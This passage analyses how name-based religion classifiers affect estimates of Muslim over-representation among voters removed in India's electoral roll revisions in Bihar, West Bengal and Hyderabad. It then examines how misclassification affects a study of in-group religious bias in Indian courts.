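Errors of this size barely change the estimate. If mislabelling alone explained the excess, the true Muslim share of the people excluded would be 16.9%. Correctly labelled Muslims would then make up 16.1% of the people excluded (0.95 × 16.9%), and non-Muslims mislabelled as Muslim would make up the other 8.6%. For that to happen, the software would have to label 10.4% of non-Muslims as Muslim. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's test in neighbouring Uttar Pradesh, their support vector machine mislabelled fewer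 than 1% of non-Muslims when it also had a relative's name.

The other two analyses keep this from settling the matter. If the true share is 24.4%, Scroll must have missed at least a third of the Muslims in its list. If Scroll's 16.3% is right, the unnamed software labelled about 11% of non-Muslims as Muslim. Unless the underlying lists differ in some undisclosed way, at least one of these analyses made far more errors than the benchmarks suggest.

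A small manual check could help decide between them. People make very few mistakes with such names, so manually classifying a random 1,000 from the excluded list would estimate the Muslim share to within about 2.5 percentage points, enough to distinguish 16% from 25%. Until someone publishes such a check, the 24.7% estimate remains disputed, even though ordinary classification errors could not have produced it.

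### Why the figures for final deletions differ

After publishing the draft, officials removed another 366,000 people from Bihar's roll. Estimates of the Muslim share of this group range from 22% to 34%.

The difference between 32% and 34% probably comes from names the software could not classify. The Wire counted 103,724 Muslims among 323,372 people, or 32.1%. Leaving out the roughly 16,000 people with no label raises the share to 33.7%, which rounds to the petitioners' figure of 34%. Leaving out unlabelled people also raises the draft figure, from 24.7% to 25.0%. Yadav and Shastri's figure for final deletions was 33%.

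The 22% comes from a later article, The Wire's *Bihar SIR Data*, which counted 74,254 Muslims among 337,693 deletions in 235 of the state's 243 seats. Unclassified names cannot explain the discrepancy between the two articles. In the Araria constituency, for example, the first article reported 4,182 Muslim deletions, while the second reported only 4,056 deletions in total, 1,601 of them Muslim. The second article's tables are also inconsistent, since its regional averages imply that Muslims made up about 25% of deletions statewide. Every version of the share exceeds 16.9%, but the counts conflict too much to support a more exact conclusion.

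The Wire's first article also calculated that a Muslim "flagged" in the draft was about 50% more likely than a non-Muslim to be permanently removed, but the figure does not measure this. The article divided the final deletions by the 6.5 million draft exclusions. The correct denominator is the draft roll, because the people deleted in the final stage were still on it.

### What a comparison with the census leaves open

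Even perfect labels would not show that officials treated Muslims unfairly. The comparison has four other weaknesses:

- The latest census is from 2011. Muslims' share of Bihar's population rose only from 16.5% to 16.9% in the decade before it, so later growth probably explains little of an excess of more than seven points.
- The census share includes children, but electoral rolls list only adults. Muslims in India are younger on average, so they are probably a smaller share of adults than of the whole population. Allowing for this would make the excess larger.
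- Names may contain more transcription errors in deleted records than in others. Yadav told the Supreme Court that Bihar's final roll contained 45,000 gibberish names, according to Bar and Bench's *45,000 gibberish names, over 4 lakh with house number '0'*. The Commission blamed translation software and said eligibility was unaffected, as The Week (2025) reports. A classifier could mislabel such names in either direction.
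- Some groups may have more legitimate deletions. If Muslims from Bihar migrate for work more often than other people do, an accurate revision would remove more of them. The Hindu found no significant difference between Muslims and non-Muslims in the official reasons for deletion, but an official reason can be wrong.

### Running the same classifier on the full roll

A better method is to apply one classifier to everyone who was on the roll before the revision, then compare the removal rates of people labelled Muslim and non-Muslim. This avoids the first two problems because the numerator and denominator both count registered adults at the same date.

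A fairer benchmark for the 24.7% also accounts for false positives. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, the software would label 17.7% of the electorate as Muslim if the true share were 16.9%. If, with the same sensitivity, it labelled 10.4% of non-Muslims as Muslim, it would label 24.7% of the whole electorate as Muslim, and the excess would disappear. A comparison with the census cannot distinguish between these two cases.

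If the classifier's error rates for each religion are the same among removed and retained voters, mislabelling shrinks a difference in removal rates but cannot create one. The method fails if name errors are concentrated in removed records, and it does not show whether the removals were legitimate.

Classifying a full electoral roll takes a lot of work but is feasible. The Hindu downloaded about 80,000 files to obtain Bihar's August roll, which it used to study gender rather than religion. Researchers have used one of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models to infer the religion of more than 25 million households in rural Uttar Pradesh. *On Measuring Muslim Segregation in Urban India* (Shah, Sugathan and colleagues, 2024) uses Bengaluru's electoral rolls to measure where Muslims live.

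### West Bengal: different lists, different results

West Bengal's revision removed voters in two main ways. Officials first dropped 5.8 million people, most of whom they listed as dead, moved or absent, according to *SIR and the BJP’s Bengal Majority* (Ray, 2026). They then held about 6 million others "under adjudication", which suspended their right to vote while judicial officers reviewed their cases. About 2.7 million of these people lost their registration.

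Many of the reviews began when software flagged a "logical discrepancy", such as a mismatch in a parent's name or an implausible age gap between parent and child. The Sabar Institute, a research organisation in Kolkata, compared these flags with the earlier exclusions. It converted the lists into text, classified the names with an open-source model, and then checked the data by hand. Newslaundry's *‘We are Chitragupta of the Bengal SIR’* (2026) reports that the model is 91% to 94% accurate. Rediff's *Muslim names in LD lists exceed population share in 4 Kolkata seats* (2026) reports the results.

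| Constituency | Muslim share of population or electorate (estimated) | Muslim share of people listed as absent, moved, dead or duplicate | Muslim share of "logical discrepancy" flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabanipur | 20% | 23% | 52% |
| Ballygunge | 50% | 42% | 77.5% |

Classification errors cannot plausibly explain the jump in Bhabanipur. Even if the model was 91% accurate and every error was a non-Muslim labelled Muslim, a list that was 20% Muslim would appear to be 29% Muslim. The same model also produced no comparable excess in the earlier list. The state election office did not respond to Rediff's requests for comment.

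Alt News, a fact-checking website, classified the full electoral rolls of Bhabanipur and Ballygunge by religion, using voters' first names and surnames. It then added four more constituencies, for a total of 1.28 million voters.

| Constituency | Muslim share of all voters | Muslim share of voters under adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Bhabanipur | 21.9% | 51.8% |
| Baharampur | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Manikchak | 49.4% | 97.4% |
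| Ballygunge | 54.3% | 76% |
| Mothabari | 69.5% | 97.4% |
| Samserganj | 82.0% | 98.8% |

Across the six constituencies, officials held 42.2% of Muslim voters and 3.5% of Hindu voters under adjudication. Alt News did not check the accuracy of its religion labels against self-reported religion, but it graded its confidence in each one. In the first two constituencies, 97.3% of the Muslim labels for voters under adjudication had the top grade. If all the other Muslim labels were wrong, the Muslim share of voters under adjudication would fall only from 66.5% to 64.7%, compared with 39.5% of the electorate. But the grades do not measure the error rate, because labels with the top grade can also be wrong.

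The exact ratios are much less certain than the direction of the gap. In Manikchak, Alt News calculated that Muslims were 42 times as likely as Hindus to be under adjudication, based on 63,689 Muslims and 1,524 Hindus. If 1% of the Muslims under review had been mislabelled as Hindu, about 640 of the 1,524 people counted as Hindu would actually be Muslim, and the true ratio would be far higher. The error rates assumed for Bihar cannot apply here, because they would turn the observed share of 97.4% into an impossible corrected share of 103%.

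Name errors were probably concentrated in the records under review, because misspellings were one reason for review. The software treated variants such as Mohammed and Muhammad as discrepancies. Most of the state's rolls are in Bangla, and a translation tool could render an abbreviation of Abdul Jabbar as "Ah! Jabbar", an example from Alt News's interview with Sabar's founder. A watermark reading "under adjudication" also covered many of the names Alt News had to read. These problems might cause a classifier to miss some Muslims or mislabel some Hindus, but errors would have to be extremely common to produce the pattern in Manikchak.

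The Wire found supporting evidence that does not depend on classifying names. Constituencies with larger Muslim populations had more voters under adjudication and more voters deleted through it. Sabar's founder believes that someone instructed the software to target Muslim names, but the evidence does not establish intent. A uniform spelling rule could also flag Muslims more often if their names have more variant spellings.

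The later deletions in Bhabanipur fit the spelling explanation. Scroll's *Bengal SIR* (2026) reports that officials deleted 3,875 of 14,113 voters after review, and that 40.1% of those deleted were Muslim by Sabar's count. If 51.8% of the people under review were Muslim, as Alt News estimated, about 21% of the Muslims reviewed lost their registration, compared with 34% of everyone else. Judging by the officials' own decisions, the initial suspicion was therefore unfounded more often for Muslims. The pattern was different in the constituency of Nandigram, where Muslims are about a quarter of the population but made up 95.5% of the deletions that Sabar analysed. Statewide, Muslims made up 70% of the 2.7 million people in the adjudication category by Sabar's count, according to Scroll's *Muslims accounted for 70% of 27 lakh voters under adjudication in Bengal* (2026).

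### Hyderabad: a large number without a denominator

In September 2026 the Sabar Institute and the Constitutional Guardians Forum estimated that 40.7% of the 1.94 million voters marked for deletion in Hyderabad had Muslim names. *Hyderabad SIR flags 19.4 lakh voters for deletion* (Bishnu J, 2026) describes the analysis as preliminary and based on name matching, and gives no accuracy figure.

The percentage does not show that Muslims were over-represented, because they were about 43% of Hyderabad district's population in the 2011 census and the report gives no Muslim share for the roll itself. Within the list, officials classified 19.8% of the Muslim-named entries as untraceable or absent, compared with 16% of the rest. This comparison is more informative because it uses the same labels on both sides, but it concerns the reason for deletion, not the chance of being deleted.

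### Religious bias in Indian courts

Indian court records also give names but not religion. *In-group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2021) used more than five million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018 to test whether judges favour defendants of their own religion. A neural network trained on the names of people whose religion was known labelled judges and defendants as Muslim or non-Muslim.

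Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could compare the gap in outcomes between Muslim and non-Muslim defendants before Muslim judges with the same gap before non-Muslim judges. If judges favoured their own group, Muslim defendants would do relatively better before Muslim judges. Overall, the estimated own-group bias was close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval.

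Mislabelling could have hidden some bias because errors in the judges' labels and in the defendants' labels each attenuate this estimate. If the errors are independent, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by both attenuation factors. The table assumes that 14% of defendants and 7% of judges are Muslim and that the true effect is 5 percentage points.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Factor for defendants | Factor for judges | Measured effect |
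|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 3.4 points |
| 90% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 2.1 points |
| 80% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.0 points |

A good classifier would reduce the measured bias by about a third, so it could not make a 5-point effect look like zero. It could reduce a true half-point effect to a third of a point, which would be hard to distinguish from no effect. The labels were also informative enough for the researchers to detect a small religious bias during Ramadan.

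Random assignment protects this study from a bias that can affect the voter-roll comparisons. If Muslims with ambiguous names were richer, hired better lawyers and won more acquittals, mislabelling them would distort the average outcome for Muslim defendants. But the distortion would be about the same before Muslim and non-Muslim judges, so it would cancel out when the two groups of judges are compared. Some of the classifier's mistakes may also matter less here, because a judge who reads an ambiguous name may make the same mistake.

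The result does not rule out religious discrimination. If Muslim and non-Muslim judges both treated Muslim defendants more harshly to the same degree, the estimated in-group bias would still be zero, even with perfect labels. The design also cannot detect police discrimination in arrests.
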